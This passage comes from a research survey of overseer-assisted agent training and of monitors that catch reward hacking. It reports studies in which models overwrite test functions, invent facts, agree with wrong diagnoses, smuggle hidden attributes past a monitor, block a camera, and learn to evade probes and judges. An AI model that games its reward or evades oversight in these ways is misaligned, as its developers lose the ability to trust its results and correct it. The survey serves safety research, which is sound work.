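Both studies also tried to measure covariate shift directly. Lauffer and colleagues compared Claude with two students that had cloned it. They ran 50 attempts per model on ten tasks and used a text-embedding model to turn the full history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers. For each turn, they fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the students' histories and another to Claude's. The Fréchet distance measures how far apart two such distributions are:

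```
FD = ‖μ_S − μ_E‖² + Tr( Σ_S + Σ_E − 2·(Σ_S·Σ_E)^½ )
```

Here μ_S and μ_E are the averages for the student and the expert, Σ_S and Σ_E describe the spread around them, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The distance is zero when the two distributions are the same.

The gap dipped slightly over the first ten turns, then rose sharply until turn 30 and more slowly after that. The curves for the 7B and 32B students were similar. Two sets of Claude's own attempts stayed close together throughout, so longer histories alone don't explain the growth.

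This supports the central claim of imitation learning theory, that a student trained to copy an expert gradually drifts into situations the expert wouldn't reach. It doesn't show how much harm the drift does, because the distance also grows when the student takes a different but equally good approach or writes in a different style, and models often cope well with unfamiliar text. Lauffer and colleagues didn't report whether training on corrections reduced the distance.

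Li and colleagues measured the reverse KL divergence on the student's own attempts, which tests whether the student still acts like the teacher in situations that its own actions lead to. They had 4B students attempt 100 tasks after different amounts of training. With cloning, the average divergence per token fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with more training. With alternating turns, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. The students trained by on-policy distillation were still at 0.126 after 3,000 samples, even though that method minimises this divergence.

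Li and colleagues attribute the slow start to the student's weak early attempts, which give the teacher little but failures to grade. When the teacher takes some of the turns, even an untrained student sees productive states. Low divergence from the teacher does not guarantee success, since a student can agree with the teacher on nearly every token and differ on the one edit that matters.

### Random takeovers and deliberate ones

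In both studies, the stronger model acted at random times. A human overseer would more often step in because something had gone wrong, and Lauffer suggests switching when the student gets off track as an alternative to switching at a random turn. Deliberate switches would use the stronger model more where the student needs help. But the student's last few turns before the switch would also be worse than average, so training on them without a mask would probably do more harm than it did in these experiments.

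Neither study used human overseers. People would find it harder to label every state, and might lack the skill to finish the task.

Both studies trained small models to fix bugs, mostly in Python. *A Few Teacher Steps* covers other kinds of tasks, but its students were even smaller, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The effect of masking is especially hard to extrapolate because it differed so much between the 7B and 32B students.

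## Repairing failed attempts with knowledge of the answer

The stronger models in the coding studies were better programmers than their students. An overseer can also help by having privileged information, which is information the agent can't see, such as the right answer, the grading rules or the hidden state of a game. Even a weak model can use it to repair a failed attempt, including one of its own. But an agent that copies a better-informed corrector may learn to act as if it had that information too.

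### Eight failures and one repair

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. All the rewards are 0, so their average and every advantage are also 0. Such groups are common on hard tasks. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 80% of groups contained no success at the start of training on a set of very hard mathematics problems.

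Now suppose a repaired attempt that succeeds replaces one of eight failures:

```
average reward:        1/8 = 0.125
spread:                √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331
repaired attempt:      (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65
each failed attempt:   (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38
```

Without a mask, training reinforces every token the agent or the corrector wrote in the repaired attempt and discourages every token in the other seven. If all eight attempts start with the same sound step and are equally long, the effects on that step cancel out because the eight advantages add up to zero. Training then mostly affects the steps where the repaired attempt differs from the others.

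### Three extra roles for the same model

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, used this effect to train agents that call tools. Their method, RTI, steps in only when all eight attempts at a task have failed. The agent then tries again under supervision, and the same model plays three further roles:

1. The validator compares each proposed step with the history and the grading evidence, such as a list of required actions. It flags only steps that are likely to ruin the attempt.
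2. The corrector also has the grading evidence. It rewrites a flagged step in the agent's own style, with as few changes as possible. Its prompt forbids any mention of the reference and any information that the agent couldn't derive from the visible history.
3. The verifier rejects the rewritten step if it leaks hidden information, invents a tool result, uses the wrong arguments or isn't a reasonable next step.

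In one example, a customer in France can't send picture messages. The agent tries to run a network check that only the customer can run. The corrector keeps the network check but asks the customer to run it.

A correction that passes the verifier must also be fairly natural for the agent. The system removes the privileged information from the prompt and measures the correction's perplexity, which is higher when the agent finds the text less likely:

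```
perplexity = exp( −average of log π(token | visible history) )
keep the correction if perplexity ≤ 5
```

A perplexity of 5 means a typical token probability of 20%. Chen and colleagues discard corrections less likely than this because unlikely corrections can make training unstable. When a correction fails either check, they keep the agent's original step.

If the supervised attempt succeeds, it replaces one of the eight failures. Tokens in the corrections then get a weight that depends on how much the correction prompt, which includes the validator's feedback, changed their probability:

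```
weight = π(token | correction prompt) / π(token | ordinary prompt),
         limited to the range 0.8 to 1.2
```

Suppose the word "Instead" has a probability of 60% with the correction prompt and 10% without it. The ratio is 6, but the limit caps the word's weight at 1.2, which raises its effective advantage from 2.65 to 3.17. A word that the correction prompt makes half as likely gets a weight of 0.8, which lowers its effective advantage to 2.12. The agent's own tokens keep a weight of 1.

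The method is based on the idea that a small early mistake often ruins an otherwise capable attempt, but statistics from the telecom training suggest much heavier editing than fixing such mistakes would require. The validator flagged 57% of 15,440 steps, and the verifier accepted the corrector's rewrites of 5,166 steps, about a third of the total, before the perplexity check.

### Results with and without the checks

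Chen and colleagues tested RTI on five benchmarks. In one, Navigation, an agent must use real map tools to plan a route with several stops. Three others simulate customer service. The fifth, Claw-Eval-Hard20, contains 20 office, research and document tasks that the untrained model rarely solved.

| Success rate (%) | Qwen3-8B, untrained | GRPO | RTI | Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | GRPO | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
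| Navigation | 22.7 | 35.3 | 57.3 | 39.3 | 71.3 | 74.7 |
| Telecom | 36.8 | 36.8 | 61.4 | 92.1 | 95.6 | 96.5 |
| Retail | 45.6 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 82.5 | 84.2 | 88.6 |
| Airline | 31.0 | 46.5 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
| Claw-Eval-Hard20 | 18.8 | 22.5 | 50.0 | 26.3 | 52.5 | 85.0 |

A much larger teacher didn't produce the same gains. With Qwen3-8B as the student, on-policy distillation reached 26.3% on Claw-Eval-Hard20. LUFFY, which inserts the teacher's own successful attempts when a whole group fails, reached 30.0%.

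The agent that scored 85% on Claw-Eval-Hard20 had trained on 160 variants of the same 20 tasks, with different names, numbers and documents. On the suite's other 179 text-only tasks, RTI raised success from 54.3% to 62.9%, compared with 56.6% for GRPO.

The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time, using Qwen3-8B:

| Success rate (%) | Navigation, one attempt | Navigation, all of four attempts | Telecom, one attempt | Telecom, all of four attempts |
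|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RTI | 57.3 | 39.3 | 61.4 | 31.6 |
| No token weights | 55.3 | 33.3 | 60.5 | 20.2 |
| No perplexity limit | 50.0 | 24.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 |
| No verifier | 26.0 | 7.3 | 38.6 | 14.9 |
| GRPO | 35.3 | 24.7 | 36.8 | 10.5 |

Training on unverified corrections was worse than no repair on Navigation, and barely better on telecom. Chen and colleagues blame leaks and other corrections the agent couldn't learn from. But the verifier also catches invented results and wrong arguments, so this test doesn't show how much harm the leaks did.

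The perplexity limit raised single-attempt scores by about seven points and consistency by more. On Navigation, a limit of 5 worked better than 3, 20 or no limit. The token weights made little difference to single attempts, but helped the agent succeed four times out of four.

### Fixing one step of a proof

Yang and colleagues' method, Intervention Training (InT), makes a much smaller repair. The model compares its failed solution to a math problem with a reference solution, finds its first mistake, and writes one replacement step. The researchers discard the replacement if it contains the final answer.

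They first tested whether such fixes help, using 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each. The model continued from several starting points, 32 times per problem:

| The model continues from | Problems solved at least once | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its original mistake | 29 | 0.07% |
| Just before the mistake | 31 | 0.07% |
| A fix written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
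| A fix written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |
| A fix by a larger model with the reference solution | 101 | 2.87% |

Retrying from just before the mistake was no better than continuing after it. Seeing the reference solution made the model's own fixes about nine times as effective, so most of their value came from knowing the answer.

InT then trains the model to imitate its original reasoning up to the mistake, followed by the fix, but leaves out the successful continuation. Of 235 problems, the model trained this way solved 202 at least once. Including the continuation reduced that to 111, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the model exploring a narrower range of solutions. Training on the fix without the reasoning before it gave 162. They suggest that this model may start differently and make mistakes that the fix doesn't address.

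InT follows this imitation stage with ordinary GRPO. On the hard training problems, it reached an average reward of 28.8%, compared with 13.5% for GRPO alone. The advantage on new problems was much smaller. The average score across four test sets was 25.1% before training, 32.0% with GRPO and 34.9% with InT. The model had eight tries per problem on two of them. Imitating the reference solutions before GRPO lowered the average to 21.2%.

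### An expert that knows where the kettle is

In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2025) adapted DAgger to experts with privileged information. In their method, LEAP, the student starts with behaviour cloning. An expert then reviews the student's failed attempts and rewrites the reasoning and action at important steps. The expert is given hidden information, such as where objects are in ALFWorld, but is instructed not to reveal it. If a phone is in a desk, for example, the expert may advise the student to search desks because people often leave phones there.

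With GPT-4o as the expert, Llama 3 8B improved from 65.7% to 91.8% on unfamiliar ALFWorld games. GPT-4o solved 65.7% when it played without the privileged information. The student also reached 91.8% when a copy of itself served as the expert, so in this game the privileged information mattered more than the expert's ability. On a shopping task, GPT-4o's corrections raised the student's score from 29.4 to 61.8, slightly above GPT-4o's own 58.4. On command-line tasks, a 70-billion-parameter student improved from 60.3% to 71.8%, about level with GPT-4o.

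Choudhury and Sodhi's theory explains why more information isn't always better. In terms of average reward per step, their guarantee is

```
student ≥ expert − H · (realizability gap + regret)
```

H measures how much performance is lost when the expert has to recover from a mistake, much like u in DAgger's bound. The realizability gap measures how far the expert's actions differ from those of the best policy that sees only what the student sees. Secrets can improve the expert's performance, but they also widen this gap.

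To test this trade-off, the researchers prompted five experts to use the secrets to different degrees. After one round of training, the student solved 73.1% of games with an expert that used no secrets, 91.0% with a moderately informed one, and 5.2% with one that used them freely. The last expert would write, for example, that it was going straight to stove burner 4 because the kettle was there. A student that learns to write such sentences has to make up the location when it plays a new game.

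### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with two boxes to explain the problem. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trains on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

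In these records, every opened box contains the prize. The model learns to open each box half the time, and to expect a prize whichever it opens:

```
P(prize | the expert opened box 1) = 1
P(prize | do(open box 1))          = 1/2
```

The notation do() means that the agent chose the action itself, without knowing what the expert knows. The location of the prize affects both the expert's choice and the result, so the expert's choice is evidence about the location. A model that mistakes the agent's own choice for such evidence will be too confident, an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

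Even contrary evidence may not correct the delusion. In another of their examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 7.7%. But if the imitator treats its own choice as an expert's, its estimate rises to 33%. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, an imitator that made this mistake settled on the wrong machine twice, while one that didn't found the best machine every time.

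Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent act and then ask the expert what it would do next, given the agent's own history. For instance, if the agent found the frog and could choose again, the expert would point to the other box. DAgger collects the same kind of label. When the expert knows something relevant that the agent doesn't, the agent needs these labels even if it predicts the expert perfectly, because recorded demonstrations can mislead it no matter how many it has. The bias matters less if the agent's observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

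Expert labels still can't teach a skill that the expert never needs. Suppose the agent could look inside a box before choosing. The expert already knows where the prize is and has no reason to look, so a student that copies it won't learn to look, even though looking would find the prize every time.

Language models show a similar effect. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees the solution. A teacher that knows the answer seldom needs words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student learns to deliberate less. In one study the paper cites, this lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to a relative 17%, although showing the teacher the solution helped models trained mainly to follow instructions.

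Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from the information it will have when deployed. By this standard, the solution to a mathematics problem is safer than the location of a kettle, because the solution follows from the problem. The student may still be unable to find the solution, however.

### What a leakage check can miss

RTI's verifier can catch an obvious leak. Chen and colleagues removed the corrector's instruction against leaks, and the corrector then addressed a customer as John and mentioned an internal line number. The verifier rejected the reply because neither detail had appeared in the conversation.

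Privileged information can also influence a choice without appearing in the text. Suppose a bug could be in either of two functions, and the corrector knows it is in the parser. The corrector writes, "I'll start with the parser", and gives a plausible reason. The sentence contains no secret or invented result, and the agent might have written it without help. But the corrector chose the parser because it knew where the bug was, which makes this choice like the expert's choice of box.

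This also distorts credit. If the agent guessed by itself, it would be wrong half the time, and training could teach it that running a diagnostic test first works better. In the repaired attempts the guess is always right, so it gets +2.65 each time. AggreVaTe has the same weakness when it favours a narrow road that only the expert can drive. Chen and colleagues did not test for this kind of hidden influence.

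The perplexity limit gives little protection against a short leak, because it averages over the whole correction. Suppose 99 tokens each have a probability of 50%, and one leaked token has a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is 2.3, well below the limit of 5. If the correction prompt made the leaked token likely, that token would also get the maximum weight of 1.2.

The verifier is the same small model as the agent and corrector. It rejected 3,573 corrections in the telecom training, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many of those contained leaks, or how many leaks it let through. InT's filter is narrower, since it discards only fixes that contain the final answer.

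The agents had no privileged information during testing, so the test results show that the corrections taught them something useful. With RTI, the agent's unaided success on the Navigation training tasks also rose above GRPO's. The checks were therefore good enough to improve performance on these benchmarks, but the results don't show that the agents learned to act only on what they knew. Navigation, for instance, scores only the final route request, so an agent isn't penalized for making an unsupported claim along the way.

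### Corrections in the agent's own style

All three methods try to keep corrections close to what the student could write itself, and the evidence mostly supports this. InT's fixes are usually under 200 tokens, in solutions that average nearly 7,000, so most of the training text is the model's own. When Chen and colleagues had a model with 397 billion parameters correct the 9-billion-parameter agent, the agent learned less than it did from its own corrections. They attribute this to the larger model's text being less familiar to the agent.

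The larger model in Yang and colleagues' experiment wrote better fixes than the small one, but "better" here meant that the fixes more often made the current attempt succeed. The experiment didn't test what the student learned from them, and a correction that helps more with finishing the task can still be worse for training.

In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) found that the best compromise between giving the teacher detailed information and keeping its behaviour close to the student's depends on the training method. They used one model as both teacher and student, and showed the teacher what a stronger model had done on the same task. When the student learned from the teacher's attempts, results were generally worse if the teacher's behaviour initially differed more from the student's. When the student wrote the attempts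 and the teacher graded them, more detailed information usually helped, even if it increased that difference.

Keeping corrections close to the agent's style also limits what they can teach. If a coding agent never uses a debugger, a correction that starts one may be too unlikely to pass a perplexity limit. A stricter limit makes training smoother but removes more of these unfamiliar corrections. On Navigation, a limit of 3 did about as well as 5 early in training but fell behind later because it discarded too many useful corrections.

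### When a cheating attempt passes

None of these three studies reports an agent that learned reward hacking from repaired attempts. The student of LEAP's most informed expert failed almost every game, so it isn't an example. Penaloza and colleagues encountered reward hacking in a customer-service benchmark, where a tool for transferring customers to a human consistently led to it. They removed the tool and did not attribute the problem to privileged information.

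Using the score to guide the repair is risky because RTI's corrector works towards whatever the grading evidence requires, so it will also steer the agent towards a flawed requirement. RTI also steps in only when every attempt fails. If one of eight coding attempts passes by overwriting the tests, RTI doesn't intervene, and the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. Preventing this requires a monitor that looks for cheating in successful attempts.

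## Monitors that step in when a model cheats

If one of eight attempts passes by cheating, a monitor can keep training from reinforcing the cheat without changing the attempt itself. After the agent finishes, the monitor either lowers the flagged attempt's reward or removes the attempt from the training batch. In the formula from the first section, the monitor changes only the weight w, and the prefixes and targets remain the agent's own. This largely avoids covariate shift, but the agent now learns from the monitor's mistakes as well as its correct decisions.

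The monitor needs information from outside the training record. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker, such as a test suite, supplies the reward. In this setting, rising reward can hide a growing share of cheating. Even a complete record of prompts, responses and verdicts is not enough to determine which passing responses are correct, because many different answers fit the same record.

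### Penalise the attempt or drop it

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares the two kinds of intervention. In its coding task, a response earns 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes the tests. A cheat earns 3.5, the same as a real solution. Suppose GRPO compares eight attempts at one problem, of which two solve it, two cheat and four fail without cheating. The table shows the advantages before rescaling, with a penalty of 3.0.

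| Monitor | Solved | Cheated, caught | Cheated, missed | Failed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.50 | – | +1.50 | −1.50 |
| Penalises both cheats | +2.25 | −0.75 | – | −0.75 |
| Drops both cheats | +2.00 | 0 | – | −1.00 |
| Penalises one, misses one | +1.88 | −1.13 | +1.88 | −1.13 |
| Drops one, misses one | +1.71 | 0 | +1.71 | −1.29 |

Penalising the cheats that the monitor catches makes the model less likely to repeat them, whereas dropping them from training leaves that likelihood unchanged. In the last two rows, the cheat that the monitor misses gets more credit than it would have without a monitor, because catching the other one lowers the group's average reward. Both methods therefore favour the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses.

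### Three tasks with a loophole

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks. They did not prompt the model to cheat or fine-tune it on examples of cheating. It answered without writing out its reasoning first.

- In the coding task, the model can define its own version of the function that runs the tests.
- In a medical chat, patients suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. A correct answer earns 1.0, but agreeing with a wrong suggestion still earns 0.5.
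- In a biography task, the reward counts the amount of detail twice as heavily as accuracy or quality, and the model learns to invent facts.

The researchers ran every experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. They counted a coding run as cheating if responses that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones at any point in training, or if the responses had become largely useless. Without a monitor, all ten coding runs counted as cheating.

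There were two kinds of monitor, a probe and a judge. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was trained on unrelated datasets to recognise deception, flattery or invented facts. The judge is a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, that reads the response and rates it for cheating. Its instructions described how the grading worked but not the loophole.

With either monitor and a penalty of 3.0, the model still cheated in most coding runs. It also learned less about programming, ending up only slightly better than before with the judge and slightly worse with the probe.

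### A high score before training predicted little

On a set of known cheats and honest answers, the Qwen3 235B judge was right 85.7% of the time and the GLM 5.1 judge 85.2%. But when they served as monitors during training, the model trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained against Qwen3 235B. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though they tested only four judges. Letting a judge reason before it answered helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

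They also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time did at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy. Random errors give the model no pattern to learn, but a real monitor, like the lunar lander's overseer, can have a consistent blind spot.

The model often learned to evade the monitor. In every run with the basic probe penalty, it first settled on cheats that the probe already misjudged. Once cheating was widespread, the model's internal activity also shifted so that the probe gave the same kind of text a lower score. The model never had direct access to the probe, only to a reward that depended on it. In the three judge runs that the researchers examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% over training. Three other judges that were not used in training lost 30% to 34% on the same runs, so replacing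 the judge afterwards would not have restored much of the lost oversight.

A probe trained on cheats from the task itself did better. Wong and colleagues built one from the output of three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place. The model did not cheat in any of them, and its internal activity did not shift. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but in those the activity shifted about as much as with the ordinary probe. Avoiding the shift this way would mean doing every large training run twice, which few developers could afford.

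A monitor can also get worse at detecting cheating without anyone noticing. One run used a very sensitive probe that flagged about 60% of responses at first and almost none by the end. The model never cheated, so all of these flags were false alarms, and the run was a complete success judged by its output. But when the researchers tested the probe on known cheats from other runs, it caught only 48% of them, down from 89% before this training.

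### What a cheat is worth

Wong and colleagues explain the results for the artificial monitors by comparing expected rewards. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time, the penalty is 3.0 and the model solves 35% of the problems it attempts honestly, which was roughly the rate when cheating broke out:

```
cheat:            0.5 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 3.0           = 0.80
honest attempt:   0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0    = 1.25
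```

The last term in the second line is the loss from false alarms, which affect 10% of honest attempts. An honest attempt is worth more than a cheat here, but with a 70% accurate monitor, a cheat is worth 1.40 and an honest attempt 0.65.

If the monitor is equally accurate on cheats and honest work, cheating and honest attempts are worth the same when its accuracy is 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems the model can solve. At s = 35%, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time for honest attempts to be worth more. The comparison is only rough, because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, and s varies between problems. On a problem the model can never solve, an honest attempt is worth only 0.20 with the 90%-accurate monitor, so cheating is still worth more.

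The same calculation shows why a real judge can fail. Before training, Qwen3 235B caught 67% of coding cheats and flagged 3.5% of honest answers. At those rates, a cheat was worth about 1.5 and an honest attempt about 1.4. If evasion reduced the judge's catch rate to 30%, a cheat would be worth 2.6.

Easier problems raise s, which makes honesty more attractive. Wong and colleagues tested this with three equal-sized sets of coding problems. The untrained model solved 20% of the hardest set, which puts the break-even accuracy at 90%, and 49% of the easiest, which puts it at about 75%. Even without a monitor, only 60% of runs on the easiest set cheated, compared with 100% on the hardest, and cheating started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easiest set made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay cheating.

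### Stronger penalties, more evasion

If the penalty doubles to 6.0, a cheat is worth −1.90 with the 90% monitor and an honest attempt is worth 0.95. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the monitor's sensitivity and the form of the intervention. They measured the strength of the monitor's signal by comparing its average penalty with the rest of the reward early in training.

Stronger signals were associated with less cheating (correlation −0.65). Small or infrequent penalties did not reduce cheating. Cheating still earned more reward overall despite the occasional penalty, so the model could continue without evading the monitor. Stronger signals from a probe were also associated with larger shifts in the model's internal activity, but this relationship was much weaker (correlation of magnitude 0.24), and the judges' signals varied too little to test it. The harshest setting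 combined a double penalty with a sliding scale, so almost every response lost some reward. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped trying to solve problems and produced useless answers that the probe did not flag.

Dropping flagged attempts gives the model the least information about the monitor. With probes, this completely prevented the internal shift, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had misjudged from the start. With judges, dropping attempts worked no better than penalizing them.

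The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive and replaced hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and used the probe to drop attempts instead of penalising them.

| Cheating compared with no monitor | Basic probe | Improved probe | Basic judge | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | No reduction | −22.4 points | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
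| Biographies | No reduction | −9 points | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical chat, both improved monitors reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe was a poor detector by ordinary standards. At the more sensitive setting, it caught 75% of the cheats and flagged 48% of the honest answers, for an overall accuracy of 61%. At a stricter setting, it was 62% accurate but caught only 18% of the cheats. Part of the improvement came from the other changes, but overall accuracy was clearly the wrong measure to optimise.

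Cheating was harder to fix on the biography task. The improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts wholesale, but the reference article supported only 32% of the claims in the resulting texts, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% without the loophole. With the probe, using easier problems and dropping attempts slightly increased cheating on this task, so not every finding from the coding task carried over. All of these results come from a single small model and loopholes the researchers knew about in advance.

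### Removing every cheat is not enough

Dropping the attempts a monitor flags can fail to prevent cheating even when the monitor is perfect. Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every cheating attempt on the coding task, and cheating still broke out in four of ten runs.

Their definition counted an attempt as a cheat only if the model replaced the test function and got the problem wrong. Attempts that replaced the function and solved the problem stayed in the training data, and in the example above each would earn an advantage of +2.00. Training therefore made replacing the test function more common, including on problems the model couldn't solve. Penalizing the failed cheats would have discouraged this.

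Filtering by outcome can also leave behind the reasoning that leads to a cheat. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Passing all the tests required a special case for the wrong one. They then built a training set in three steps:

1. They generated solutions with an extra instruction to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases. The model cheated 28% of the time.
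2. They removed every cheat, first with a language-model judge and then by hand, which left 146 honest solutions.
3. They trained the model on these solutions with the extra instruction deleted from the prompt.

The trained model cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind, even though every training example was honest. Cheating fell when the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompt.

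The difference is an off-policy effect. The same model wrote all the text, but in response to an instruction that the trained model isn't given. Without the instruction, the model would have written such text less often. The model mentioned the tests in its reasoning for half of the honest solutions, and for 32% it said it intended to pass them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of 100 attempts made with the instruction contain reasoning about how to pass the tests, and 28 of those 60 go on to cheat. The filter removes the 28, leaving 72 attempts, and 32 of them (44%) still contain that reasoning. If only 10% of attempts contain it without the instruction, training on the 72 pushes the model from 10% towards 44%. The 32 examples also teach the model to finish such reasoning honestly. These effects oppose each other, and which is stronger depends on how the model behaves before this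 training.

Results with other models fit this account. Training on the same examples made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheat less. Those two already cheated often, so the examples presumably did less to teach them to consider cheating. In every case, omitting the instruction from the training prompt led to more cheating than including it.

The visible reasoning may not be the only cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how a model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. If a model told to be obsessed with cats writes lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists sometimes starts to prefer cats. Such transfer might explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the examples. Training on the code alone would have helped separate the two causes, but Azarbal and colleagues did not do this. They also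 don't think this mechanism explains cheating by today's leading models.

### Corrected attempts that still lean towards the exploit

An overseer's correction can produce the same kind of example. In the ten-step attempt, the agent's reasoning at the end of step 3 leads towards the overwrite, but the overseer's edit lets the attempt pass without cheating. A filter that checks the final code for cheating would keep the attempt.

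Here the agent wrote the reasoning itself, so copying it wouldn't make it more common in the way that the deleted instruction did. Instead, the overseer changes the reward that the reasoning receives. Without the correction, the attempt would have ended in a cheat, and a good monitor would have penalised the whole attempt, including the reasoning that led to the cheat. After the correction, the attempt succeeds and training rewards the same reasoning. The more reliably an overseer corrects such attempts, the more often training rewards the agent for planning to cheat.

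A loss mask on step 4 leaves this reasoning in the training loss, so the mask should start where the agent begins to favour the exploit. Penalising the reasoning is riskier. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties based on a model's written reasoning failed to stop the cheating and taught the model to disguise its reasoning. A mask gives the agent no incentive to disguise its reasoning, but it doesn't discourage the plan either, so the developer still needs some attempts in which the plan leads to a bad result.

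A corrector can also introduce the problem. If its instructions describe the loophole it guards against, its replacement text may discuss that loophole. An agent that trains on this text without the instructions is then in the same position as GPT-4o-mini. Nobody has tested this on corrected agent trajectories, but it would be easy to check how often the corrections mention the loophole.

### Rewards that don't flow back

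All of these monitors need to recognise cheating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) for cases where the overseer can't do so.

The method targets plans in which several steps together produce an undeserved reward that no single step would earn. Suppose the coding agent moves the test file to another folder at step 2, which looks like tidying up, and this later lets it change the file unnoticed. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives step 2 credit for the tests that pass at the end. In MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward and the overseer's approval:

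```
ordinary RL:  choose the action at step t to maximise  r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + ...
MONA:         choose the action at step t to maximise  r_t + approval_t
```

The overseer bases its approval on how useful it expects the step to be for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Later success adds no reward for moving the test file, so training gives the agent no incentive to move it, even if the overseer never suspects anything.

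Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three tasks. The first two used a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and both methods used the same rewards at each step.

| Task | Multi-step cheat | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct tests that are trivially easy to pass | High measured reward, poor results on hidden tests | Lower measured reward, better results on hidden tests |
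| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Smuggle the nationality into the summary | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and both agents learned to avoid the penalty almost entirely. A developer who looked only at the monitor would have thought them equally well behaved. The researchers detected the cheat by changing only the nationality in the original applications. The ordinary agent's score then dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

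The camera task shows the mechanism most simply. Each box in the hole gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives −0.01. The camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, so blocking it lets the agent put in a second box. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the step that blocks the camera with part of that second reward. Under MONA, the step's reward is −0.01, and it gets no approval because it doesn't help deliver one box. In the original team's data for a neural-network version of the task, reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and succeeded in 99.9%.

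### Approval without hindsight

The guarantee depends on where the approval comes from. A developer might try to improve the approval by letting another system finish the task from the current step and using the result as the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task with a frozen model, cheating came back, as the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use the applicant's nationality. AggreVaTe's labels also depend on someone else finishing the task, so they are safe only if the expert wouldn't complete, even unknowingly, a cheat that the learner had prepared.

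Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible beforehand, which makes it less accurate. But the overseer's foresight doesn't have to be perfect. In the camera task, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and still found settings that gave good behaviour. With very noisy approval, however, the agent had to look several steps ahead to solve the task, and an agent that looked too far ahead blocked the camera. *MONA Three Month Later*, a follow-up by the same team, compares familiar methods by how far ahead the agent looks. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of single responses is close to the short-sighted end of the scale, and ordinary reinforcement learning is at the far-sighted end.

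A learned overseer is harder to get right than an ideal one. Heath replaced the exact approval in the camera task with classifiers trained on sample attempts. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so this result provides almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

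MONA also gives up some performance by design, because preventing the agent from learning harmful plans that its overseer doesn't understand also prevents it from learning brilliant ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. An overseer who agreed with them would not have approved the move.

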